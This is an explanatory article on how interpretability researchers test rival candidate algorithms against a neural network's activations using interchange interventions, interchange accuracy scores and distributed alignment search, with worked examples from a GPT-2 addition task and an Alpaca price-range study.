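# Choosing between rival algorithms that each partly explain a neural network

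## How an algorithm is tested against a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the steps a trained neural network takes between its input and its output. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in fixed ways, and passes a new list (its activations) to the next layer, until the last layer gives an answer. Anyone who has the network can rerun this arithmetic and read off every value, but millions of multiplications are too many for a person to use as an explanation. A usable explanation would be something like "it adds the first two numbers, then the third", provided that were true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to cognitive science, which can describe a mind by its biochemistry or by its outward behavior, and where much of the interest lies in the level between.

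Researchers usually start by writing down a small algorithm that would solve the task, as a guess at what the network does. They then run experiments to see whether the network's internal states behave as the algorithm's steps would. Most guesses pass some tests and fail others, and quite different guesses can get similar scores, so researchers have to choose between them.

### The candidate and its place in the network

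A candidate algorithm, in this line of work, is a small causal model: a set of named variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from the others. Some variables are inputs and one is the output. Whatever lies between them is an intermediate variable, and the intermediate variables carry the claim about how the network works. (Papers also call the candidate a "high-level model" or a "hypothesis".)

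Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a task small enough to follow by hand. They took GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, and trained it further until it gave the right answer to every prompt of the form "X+Y+Z=", where X, Y and Z are whole numbers from 1 to 10. That makes 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote down seven candidates, each with a single intermediate variable P:

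- P holds just one of the inputs (X, Y or Z), and all the adding happens in the last step.
- P holds the sum of two inputs (X+Y, Y+Z or X+Z), and the last step adds the remaining one.
- P holds X+Y+Z, and the last step only passes it on.

The candidate with P = X+Y+Z is the trivial algorithm. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it fits perfectly but explains nothing about the steps. Pîslar and colleagues point out that the list of candidates could be endless, because one can always add useless steps to an algorithm without changing its answers.

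All seven candidates give the right sum on every input, and so does the network, so comparing answers cannot separate them. The test has to examine the network's activations, and for that a candidate needs an alignment, which is the claim that a given part of the activations plays the role of a given variable. For example, "the network adds X and Y first" is too vague to test until an alignment specifies where X+Y is held, such as in particular directions in the activations after layer 7. An experiment can then contradict the claim.

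### Swapping one value

The experiment, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the source and records the value of P, then runs the base, replaces P with the recorded value, lets the computation finish, and reads the output. The researcher does this in both the candidate and the network, where P is the part of the activations that the alignment picks out. The researcher can work out the candidate's output by hand, but doesn't know the network's output before running the experiment.

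The usual reason for copying a value from a second input, rather than setting the activations to zero or adding random numbers to them, is that the copied value is one the component would take on in normal use, according to *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). *MIB* also notes that many papers call the operation "activation patching", a wider term that includes zeroing and random changes.

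With the base (1,2,3) and no intervention, the answer is 6. The candidate that sums X and Y first computes P = 7+5 = 12 on the source (7,5,4). Putting that 12 into the base run, where Z is still 3, changes the answer to 15. The candidate that sums Y and Z first computes P = 5+4 = 9 on the same source, and adding the base's X, which is 1, gives 10. The table lists all seven candidates, and its last column gives the results for another source, (4,5,6).

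| What P holds | P on the source (7,5,4) | Predicted answer | Predicted answer with source (4,5,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| X+Y | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Y+Z | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| X+Z | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| X+Y+Z (trivial) | 16 | 16 | 15 |

The next step is to swap the corresponding activations in the network. If the network then outputs 15, that counts for the candidate that sums X and Y first, and against the claim that this part of the activations holds Y+Z, X+Z or the full sum. An output of 10 would favor Y+Z in the same way. If the output stays at 6, the overwritten part made no difference for this pair. An output of 11 would match none of the seven candidates' predictions.

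With the source (4,5,6), the same experiment would be nearly useless for choosing between the pairwise candidates. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so all three candidates predict 12, whichever two numbers the swap carries over. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used this base and source to introduce the method, and they illustrate the mechanics well enough. But deciding between two candidates requires a discriminating pair, meaning a base and source for which the candidates predict different outputs. Such pairs are common in the addition task. When the base and source are drawn at random, the X+Y and Y+Z candidates agree only if X and Z shift by the same amount, which happens about 7 percent of the time.

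A subtler problem is that a part of the network that stores X and Y side by side, without adding them, would also produce 15, because the swap would carry both numbers over. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of this. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, one part seemed to hold the relation between two words (for instance, that a taxi is a kind of car). A further search split that part almost perfectly into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, which showed that it stored the two words rather than a computed relation. In another network, which compared pairs of objects, the same kind of search failed to break "these two are equal" down into the objects themselves, so that network does seem to have computed the relation.

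### From single swaps to a score

One successful swap is, in the words of Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, only "a piece of evidence". The addition task alone has a million ordered pairs of inputs. So researchers run many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted, which is the interchange accuracy (papers abbreviate it to IIA, for "interchange intervention accuracy"):

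$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here D is the set of base and source pairs, N is the network and A is the candidate algorithm. The subscript P←s means "with P set to the value it takes on the source s". The bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the formula gives ordinary task accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues observe. When the inputs differ, interchange accuracy is a stricter measure, and a network with perfect task accuracy can still score poorly on it.

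### Finding the alignment

So far the alignment has been given. In practice, finding it takes most of the effort, and a bad alignment can make a good candidate fail. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output that computes AND (true only if both inputs are true). The obvious candidate stores the first input in one variable and the second in another. If these variables are aligned with the two neurons, the candidate fails the test. With base (false, true) and source (true, true), it predicts "true" after a swap of the first variable, but the network outputs "false". This happens because the network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a blend of both. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees and swapping the first coordinate there makes every prediction correct, without changing the network or the candidate.

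Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, looks for such a rotation automatically. At a chosen layer, it rotates the activations of the base and the source into new coordinates, replaces some of the base's coordinates (a subspace) with the source's, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The base's activations $h_b$ become $h_b + R(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$, where $h_s$ is the source's activations and the k columns of the matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. DAS then compares the network's output with the candidate's prediction and adjusts only R, using gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction that also trains neural networks), so that the two agree more often over many pairs. The network and the candidate stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the size k; Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and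 256 dimensions at each of the 12 layers.

DAS trains a separate rotation for each candidate algorithm, using that candidate's own predictions as the target, so each candidate is judged on the best subspace the search could find for it. The evidence against the Y+Z candidate is that the search finds no subspace whose swap reliably gives 10. The fact that swapping the X+Y subspace gives 15 is not enough by itself.

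The method also works on larger models. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied it to questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They copied the subspace for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the subspace carries the starting month, the model should answer December. Just before one processing step in layer 18, swaps of this kind gave the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after that step, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points. The authors take this to mean that the model had begun to combine the month with the number of months to add. A candidate's score therefore applies only to the place in the network where it was tested.

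### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

Some published scores at the right location are near 1, but many are lower. On the addition task, every candidate except the trivial one was only partly accurate in the network's middle layers. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested a well-known algorithm for how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something away, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For an intermediate step of that algorithm, interchange accuracy was 0.645 in the unmodified network, and 0.735 and 0.930 in two altered versions. For the variable that represents the output, it was at least 0.985 in all three, but a high score is easy to get there because a variable so close to the answer is nearly the same as the trivial algorithm.

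A middling score may also reflect the search more than the candidate. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, answers multiple-choice questions. Their candidate algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For the position variable, a full DAS search scored 0.92, while one version of their faster method, which matches the effects of swaps without training a rotation, averaged 0.43 and varied widely from run to run. They add that a high score supports the alignment on the pairs tested but does not prove an exact match.

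Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 0.7, even after a good search, means that the analysis is mostly successful or that the candidate could be a completely misleading account of the network. Either is possible. A network might add X and Y first on 84 percent of inputs and do something else on the rest. If a swap works only when base and source both belong to the 84 percent, the X+Y candidate scores about 0.7 (0.84 × 0.84), and it is mostly right. Another network might always add Y and Z first, but be tested on a carelessly chosen set in which 70 percent of the pairs are like (1,2,3) and (4,5,6). On all of those pairs, swapping the part that holds Y+Z makes the network give the answer that the X+Y candidate predicts. The score is again 0.7, although the candidate is wrong about how the network handles every input.

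How much a score means also depends on the number of possible answers. The sum of three numbers from 1 to 10 can take 28 values, so chance matches are fairly rare. On a yes-or-no task, random guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is much less impressive than it would be for sums.

Early work tried to avoid partial scores by looking for the largest set of inputs on which a candidate passes every swap. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed swap disqualifies the whole set. But using partial scores requires some choices that the score itself does not determine.

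One choice in testing an algorithm against a network is how much accuracy to give up for a simple and informative account. If accuracy is the only criterion, the trivial algorithm always wins. A candidate with enough special cases can match nearly anything, but it ends up about as hard to understand as the network. A candidate can also gain accuracy by making non-trivial claims about fewer inputs, so its coverage (the share of inputs for which it makes such a claim) has to be weighed too.

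Two candidate algorithms may score equally well. This is harmless when one is the other with variables left out, because both can be true. For example, "it outputs X+Y+Z" is compatible with "it adds X and Y, then Z". But "it adds X and Y first" conflicts with "it adds Y and Z first", at least as descriptions of the same computation. If conflicting candidates score alike, either the tests contain too few pairs that distinguish them, or the alignments are flexible enough to fit both, or the network does one on some inputs and the other on the rest.

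If a network runs deterministically, repeating the same swap on the same pair gives the same wrong answer, so the failures, or residual, are not random. Calling them noise can only mean that nobody has found a short description of them that predicts new ones. If they cluster where X is greater than 6, for example, a second mechanism is probably at work there, and the 0.7 was an average over two different kinds of cases.

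## What theory says a partial score means

The theory behind interchange accuracy starts from the case in which every swap succeeds. It relates a detailed model (here the network) to a simple one (the candidate algorithm) through a translation from the network's states to the candidate's. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the candidate. If the two procedures always give the same result, the candidate is an exact abstraction of the network.

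In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that simple models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a climate model of El Niño that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to one variable each. It predicts the effect of wind on temperature well, but not perfectly. So they ask how far the simple model's result is from the result of running the detailed model and then simplifying its output.

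### Worst cases and averages

Answering that requires a measure of the distance between two results. In the addition task, the distance between 15 and 10 could be 5, or it could be 1, meaning only that the answers differ. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the researcher, who may care about some variables and not others.

Their basic measure is the largest distance over all allowed interventions and all inputs. If distance only records whether two answers differ, this measure is too coarse for choosing between candidates, because one failed swap in a million gives the same score as a million failures. It is more useful when distance records the size of the error, and it can then rank candidates very differently from interchange accuracy. For example, a candidate whose predictions are always off by 1 has an interchange accuracy of 0 and a worst-case error of 1. A candidate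 that is right on 99 percent of swaps and off by 20 on the rest has an interchange accuracy of 0.99 and a worst-case error of 20.

Beckers and colleagues also use probability in several ways. One version averages the distance over inputs for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another measures the probability of an error of at least a given size, for researchers who don't mind small errors. A third weights interventions by how likely they are, because one intervention on the simple model can correspond to many on the detailed one. In their example, setting a room to 70°F normally doesn't mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though the average temperature would be the same.

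The same thing happens with swaps. In the addition task, 90 different sources set P = X+Y to 12, among them (7,5,4) and (2,10,1). The candidate predicts the same effect for all of them, but their actual effects on the network may differ. The third version averages over all sources that give the same P, then scores the candidate by its worst value of P. Suppose the X+Y candidate fails whenever P is 19 or 20 and succeeds otherwise. Only 3 percent of random sources have such a sum, so its interchange accuracy is 0.97, but the third version gives it the same score as a candidate that always fails.

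Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to leaving the choice of distance open. To choose a distance, a researcher must already have decided how much each variable of the simple model matters, which is odd to settle before comparing simple models. And a researcher who knows what the model is for would do better to test it on that use directly. The first objection is weaker for interchange accuracy, because it compares only final answers, and all the candidates for a task give the same kind of answer.

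### Interchange accuracy as one setting of three choices

*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, covers these options with one definition. A researcher picks a function that compares two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the comparisons in one number. The researcher can then use a cutoff to turn the number into a verdict. The definition gives interchange accuracy when the comparison is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, the distribution covers interchange interventions, and the statistic is the mean. It gives the worst-case measure when the statistic is the maximum distance.

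These choices can change the score considerably. In one example, Geiger and colleagues compare the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. The two are equal unless there is a carry, in which case they differ by 10. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the mean difference, which Geiger and colleagues use, is 4.5. The same simplification would score 0.55 if the score were the share of exact matches, and its worst-case error would be 10.

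Interchange accuracy compares only outputs, so even a score of 1 doesn't prove that a candidate is an exact abstraction. A swap can produce the right final answer while some other intermediate variable takes a value that the candidate rules out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested how often this matters. They built ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, from a gas to a computer chip, and compared over thirty measures. In six further experiments, they subtly corrupted a correct explanation. Interchange accuracy detected the error in two of these, and their own measure detected it in all six. Their measure can compare several variables at once, and it also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. They wrote the alignments by hand, so the results are weak evidence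 about cases where a search has to find the alignment.

Méloux and colleagues average the errors rather than taking the worst, because an average is easier to estimate from a sample. The worst error in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst error overall, and a sample can easily miss rare failures altogether. In one experiment, they tested a wrong explanation of networks compiled from a known program that ranks the numbers in a list. The explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens one time in ℓ for a list of length ℓ. Detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. That number depended on how rare the failure was, and hardly at all on the size of the network. By the same arithmetic, 300 random swaps have about a 5 percent chance of missing a failure that affects 1 percent of pairs.

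### Only discriminating pairs can separate two candidates

Suppose two candidates, A and B, share one fixed alignment, so that testing either of them means swapping the same part of the activations. Each base and source pair then produces a single network output. If A and B predict the same answer for that pair, the output matches both or neither, and the pair adds equally to both scores. Any difference has to come from the discriminating pairs:

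$$\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)=d\,(a-b)$$

Here d is the share of discriminating pairs in the test set, and a and b are the shares of those pairs on which the network gives A's answer and B's answer. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the gap is 0.3 if every pair discriminates (d = 1) but 0.03 if one pair in ten does (d = 0.1). A small gap can therefore mean either that the candidates do about equally well on the discriminating pairs or that the test set contains few such pairs.

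In the addition task, "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" agree only when X and Z change by the same amount from base to source. If the numbers are uniform from 1 to 10, a change of k has probability (10 − |k|)/100, so the chance that both change equally is

$$\sum_{k=-9}^{9}\left(\frac{10-|k|}{100}\right)^2=\frac{670}{10{,}000}=6.7\%$$

The other 93.3 percent of random pairs distinguish the two candidates, so random pairs are a good test here. A test set that changes only Y and holds X and Z fixed couldn't distinguish them, because both would predict the same answer on every pair. The candidate that stores only Y and the trivial algorithm would also predict that answer. Such a set could tell these four apart from the three candidates whose variable doesn't involve Y, but not from one another.

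The share of discriminating pairs also limits how well two candidates can both score. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two models as the share of interventions on which their answers differ. Two different models can be at distance zero, but the triangle inequality still holds, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. With a fixed alignment, a candidate's failure rate is its distance from the network, so two candidates' failure rates must add up to at least the distance between them. For "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first", that distance is 0.933 on random pairs. At least one of them must therefore score below 0.54, and they can't both score 0.7, because their failure rates would add up to only 0.6.

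The identity and the limit both break down when each candidate has its own learned alignment, as in DAS. The researcher then swaps one subspace to test A and another to test B, and the network can give two different outputs for the same pair. One swap may succeed and the other fail even where the candidates agree, which adds a term:

$$\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)=(1-d)(a'-b')+d\,(a-b)$$

The new rates a′ and b′ are the success rates on the pairs where the candidates agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the candidates agree on 80 percent of the pairs, and that A succeeds on 95 percent of those and B on 75 percent. On the remaining pairs, A succeeds 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent. A then scores 0.84 and B scores 0.72, although B does better on the pairs where they disagree, which are the only ones that can distinguish them. A may have won only because the search found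 a cleaner subspace for it.

Both candidates can also get a perfect score if each is aligned to the network separately. If a layer still holds X, Y and Z in three separate directions, swapping two of them at a time confirms both "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first", even though the network hasn't added anything yet. Reporting success on the discriminating pairs separately removes the extra term in the formula but doesn't solve this problem.

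Researchers can also deliberately search for discriminating pairs. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on images of three handwritten digits in colored ink, where the first digit determines which of the other two the network should classify as large or small. In the training images, the color followed the size of the digit, so using color worked as well as using shape. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks departed from the shape rule 26 percent of the time. To find out which features a network uses, their method repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and drops the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. The edits totaled 4.0 units in size per image on average, against 33.9 for random interventions.

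The saving has a drawback, because the method never tests what all the candidates have in common. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks that bypassed an internal unit every candidate relied on. When the method could intervene on that unit and make fairly large changes, 97 percent of its runs certified a wrong account. Twenty random interventions exposed 69 percent of these errors. So discriminating pairs are the efficient way to rank candidates, but finding out whether the best one is any good still requires a random sample.

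### Changing the pairs can reverse the ranking

A score is an average over pairs, so two researchers can test the same candidates on the same network and rank them differently if they use different pairs. The invented numbers in this table describe a network that mostly adds X and Y first when the base's X is 5 or less, and more often adds Y and Z first when it is 6 or more. Both candidates use the same alignment.

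| Candidate | Success when the base's X is 1–5 | Success when the base's X is 6–10 | Score if 75% of pairs have a low X | Score if 25% of pairs have a low X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Y and Z first | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The network is the same in the last two columns. "X and Y first" leads whenever more than 40 percent of the pairs have a low X, so on uniform random inputs it would lead by 0.50 to 0.40. Both overall rankings are correct for their own mix of inputs, but the success rates within each group give much more information about the network than either average.

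An online essay, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes an extreme case of this dependence. A model has two inputs that are always equal in the test set, but only one of them affects the output. A candidate that uses the other input passes every test but fails when the two inputs differ. Something similar would happen in the addition task if every prompt had X equal to Z, as in (3,5,3) and (8,2,8). X and Z would always change by the same amount, so no pair of prompts could distinguish "X and Y first" from "Y and Z first".

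In the comments on the essay, one reader suggests that an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The author agrees that this would make the predictions correct, but replies that the explanation would still identify the wrong cause. Both points seem right. Stating the condition makes clear where the score applies, and that may be enough for someone who only needs predictions for equal inputs. But anyone who wants to know which input the network uses has to test pairs in which the inputs differ.

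### Nested and incompatible candidates

At most one of "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" can describe a given computation, so a higher score for one on the discriminating pairs is evidence against the other, at least at that place in the network and on those inputs. Even a perfect score may not show which algorithm the network uses, since exhaustive searches on small networks have found many algorithms that score perfectly.

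Other candidates are nested, meaning that one is the other with variables left out. For example, one candidate computes P = X+Y, then Q = P+Z, and outputs Q. Without P, it becomes the trivial algorithm, which computes Q directly from the inputs. Similarly, one candidate for judging whether a price lies in a given range may check only the lower limit, while another checks both limits. Two nested candidates can both be true, so the success of the smaller one is not evidence against the larger.

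Leaving out a variable can't spoil an exact fit. The smaller candidate predicts only the effects of swapping the remaining variables, and those predictions match the larger candidate's, which were already correct. Geiger and colleagues illustrate leaving out a variable, which they call marginalization, with a small network that finds the larger of two numbers using three hidden neurons, one of which holds the sum of the inputs. A description that leaves out this neuron and computes the output from the inputs and the other two neurons is still exact for swaps of those two.

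Simplifying the values of a variable is riskier. In the same example, Geiger and colleagues replace the two remaining neurons with a yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The simplified model still gives the right answer on ordinary inputs, but its output can differ from the network's after a swap. With base (1,2) and source (10,1), the two neurons carry over the source's difference of 9, so the network outputs 6, while the simplified model outputs 1.

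When a candidate fits only partly, the effect of leaving out a variable depends on how the score combines the variables. Suppose swaps of P succeed 70 percent of the time and swaps of Q always succeed. If the score is the average over variables, the full candidate gets 0.85, and dropping Q lowers it to 0.7. If a trial counts as a success only when the swaps of every variable succeed, the full candidate gets 0.7. Dropping Q leaves this unchanged, and dropping P raises it to 1. Under this rule, leaving out a variable can never lower the score, because it only removes conditions that a trial has to meet. Similarly, leaving out a variable can't increase the worst-case error, because the maximum is taken over fewer tests.

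Rischel and Weichwald study simplification in several steps and want the total error to be no larger than the sum of the steps' errors. They show that KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, doesn't guarantee this. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Under KL divergence, removing the influence of one and then of the other gives errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. With the measure they propose, the steps give 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. When the total can't exceed the sum, an exact simplification step can't increase the error, so the simpler candidate is at least as close to the network as the one it came from.

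A researcher who relies on such a score alone will therefore tend to favor less detailed candidates. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) simplify a model of smoking and lung cancer to two variables, smoking and general health, with an error of about 0.385. Reducing it to a single variable brings the error down to 0, because a one-variable model contains no causal effects that could be wrong, but the model no longer includes smoking. Zennaro and colleagues therefore propose also measuring information loss, by translating the simple model's prediction back into the detailed variables and comparing it with the detailed model's prediction.

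## Direct comparisons of rival algorithms in trained networks

The price-range task comes from the first comparison of candidate algorithms inside a large language model. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if something cost between two stated amounts, and otherwise no, and then gave a price. All the amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The ranges were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones. On these ranges, it was right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues had few alternatives to this task, because they also tried math, logic and coding problems on several models of that generation and mostly struggled to find any that the models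 could do well.

### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues wrote down four candidates, each of which would answer every prompt correctly:

- "Left boundary" stores whether the price is above the lower limit. Its last step checks the upper limit and combines the two results.
- "Both boundaries" stores the two checks as separate yes-or-no variables, and answers yes if the price passes both.
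- "Mid-point distance" finds the middle of the range, and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width. Wu and colleagues swapped only the mid-point.
- "Bracket identity" stores the two limits as a single variable, and its last step compares the price with them.

The table shows what the candidates predict for a pair of inputs from the paper's appendix. The base has a price of 1.50 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50. The source has a price of 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50.

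| Candidate | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Above the lower limit: true | Yes |
| Both boundaries, swapping the lower check | Above the lower limit: true | Yes |
| Both boundaries, swapping the upper check | Below the upper limit: false | No |
| Mid-point distance | 6.00 | No |
| Bracket identity | 3.50 to 8.50 | No |

Under the left-boundary candidate, the swap makes a price of 1.50 pass the lower check. Since 1.50 is also below 7.50, the answer becomes yes. Under the mid-point candidate, the price is 4.50 from the copied mid-point. That is more than half the width of the base's range (2.50), so the answer is no. The correct answer without any swap is also no, so for this pair, a swap that had no effect would count as a success for mid-point distance and bracket identity.

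### Rescaling the scores

Alpaca has 32 layers, each holding 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Wu and colleagues searched seven of the layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They used a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, so they didn't have to try each size. For each candidate, they trained on 20,000 examples, tested on 1,000 and kept the best of three runs.

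The peak score in the next table is the highest at any layer and token. The baseline is the approximate score with a random rotation in place of the learned one. The last column rescales the peak so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy on the task:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{peak score}-\text{baseline}}{0.85-\text{baseline}}$$

| Candidate | Peak score | Baseline | Rescaled score |
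|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A random subspace usually holds nothing relevant, so swapping it rarely changes the answer. Such a swap counts as a success when the candidate algorithm predicts no change. Mid-point distance and bracket identity predict no change more often, so their baselines are higher.

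Task accuracy is a natural upper end for the scale, because Alpaca makes mistakes even without a swap, while the candidate algorithms never do. It isn't a strict limit, since Left boundary's score exceeds it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can sometimes put the network in a better state than its own processing did.

Rescaling leaves the order of the candidates unchanged but makes the gap much wider. Bracket identity's raw score is 84 percent of the score for both boundaries, but its rescaled score is less than half. The low rescaled values are rough because they depend heavily on the baseline. In one check, Wu and colleagues compared scores with the 0.66 scored by a rule that always gives the most frequent answer. If that were the baseline for all four candidates, mid-point distance would drop to 0.21 and bracket identity to 0.32, while both boundaries would hardly change, at 1.05.

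### Where in the network the scores were high

A peak score is the best of many attempts, so Wu and colleagues also looked at the pattern of scores across layers and tokens. The two boundary candidates scored high around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and again in later layers at the last token of the prompt, but their scores fell sharply at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes checking the limits soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

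This pattern would be expected of a real intermediate step, since the result of a comparison can't exist before the network has read the price and needn't be present at every position afterwards. For mid-point distance and bracket identity, the scores were above the baseline at every position. A subspace that merely pushes the answer towards yes or no could produce such scores without representing a mid-point or a range.

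The pattern is good evidence for the boundary checks but weaker evidence against the other candidates. The range comes before the price in the prompt, so the network can compute a mid-point before it reads the price, and the search didn't cover the range's tokens. Wu and colleagues did test the token just before the price as a control, expecting to find nothing. That is a fair control for the boundary checks, which need the price, but a mid-point could already be there.

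Another problem with bracket identity is that Alpaca must represent both limits somewhere to do the task. Swapping the activations of all the range's tokens at the very start would be much like typing a different range, so bracket identity would probably score about as high as task accuracy there. Its low score therefore means that the search found no single later token from which Alpaca still reads the whole range. This is compatible with the boundary checks, since the network could first store the range and then compare the price with each limit.

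### Random networks and wrong answers

Two calibration tests show how much of a score the search could produce by itself. At layer 10, just after the price, a random rotation lowered the score for both boundaries from 0.83 to 0.53. So the high score there depends on a particular subspace, and most others of the same size would not produce it.

In the other test, Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights, which can't do the task. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.69, depending on the token. The search found subspaces that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no", and could equally well find ones that pushed it towards "dog" or "give". Mid-point distance and bracket identity scored 0.70 and 0.72 in the trained network, barely above the highest score in the untrained one.

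Wu and colleagues also split the test inputs by whether Alpaca answered them correctly. For both boundaries, the peak score was 0.88 on the inputs it got right and 0.71 on those it got wrong. They compare the 0.71 with Alpaca's task accuracy of 0 on the inputs it got wrong, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those inputs but narrowly misses the right answer.

But 0 is too low a baseline. A swap that has no effect leaves Alpaca's wrong answer in place, and that answer matches the candidate's prediction whenever the swap should have flipped the right answer. For this candidate, that should happen about half the time, so 0.5 is a better baseline for the 0.71. The locations are more convincing evidence, because across layers and tokens, the scores on wrong answers correlated at 0.84 with those in the main experiment.

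### Transfer to new prompts

If a subspace holds the result of a comparison, it should still hold it when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for left boundary on only the range 5.49 to 8.49, then tested it on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The alignment scored 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one, equal to task accuracy both times.

For both boundaries, they put one of twenty unrelated sentences, such as a remark about koalas taking naps, in front of the prompt. They also changed the answer words from yes and no to "True" and "False". In each case, the peak score was 0.83 and task accuracy was 0.84. With the new answer words, the pattern of scores changed mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the network is presumably already preparing to output a particular word.

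The subspaces from the random network scored 0 on all these checks, so transfer is better evidence than a high score on the original prompts. But Wu and colleagues ran the transfer tests only on the boundary candidates. The test with a fixed range couldn't have included mid-point distance or bracket identity, because every source would have had the same mid-point and limits as the base. The tests with added sentences and new answer words could have included them, which would have made the comparison fairer.

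### One boundary or two

The left-boundary algorithm scored 0.90 and the both-boundaries algorithm scored 0.86. With 1,000 test examples, the sampling error on each score is about one percentage point, so the difference is probably more than chance. But it is poor evidence that Alpaca doesn't store the result of the upper-boundary check. The both-boundaries algorithm includes the left-boundary check, so both algorithms can be true. It was also harder to fit, because the search had to find two subspaces of equal size in a single rotation, and Wu and colleagues attribute its slightly lower scores to this.

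The score for the both-boundaries algorithm also averages over swaps of two variables, the lower check and the upper check. If half the swaps tested each check and the lower one still succeeded 90 percent of the time, the upper one must have succeeded about 82 percent of the time, only a little below task accuracy. Reporting the two checks separately, or testing a candidate that stores only the upper check, would show whether this is right. On the published numbers, the both-boundaries algorithm seems the better choice because it explains more of how Alpaca reaches its answer and fits about as well as it could, given Alpaca's mistakes.

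Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the many algorithms that could solve the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that there is no systematic method for deciding which candidates to test. The Alpaca study shows that boundary checks are a much better account than the alternatives it tested, but an untested algorithm might be better still.

### Counting up and down, or up and up

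In the Alpaca study, most of the candidates could be true together. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) compared programs that conflict more directly. They trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and then to produce the same number of responses and stop. One program tracks the phase of the task and keeps a single count, which it raises for each item and lowers for each response, stopping at zero. A rival program counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

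Swaps can distinguish these programs. Suppose the base has had five items and two responses so far, and the source has had four items and three responses. Without a swap, the base has three responses left. The up-down program's count on the source is 1, so copying it into the base leaves one response. Under the up-up program, copying either the item count or the response count leaves two.

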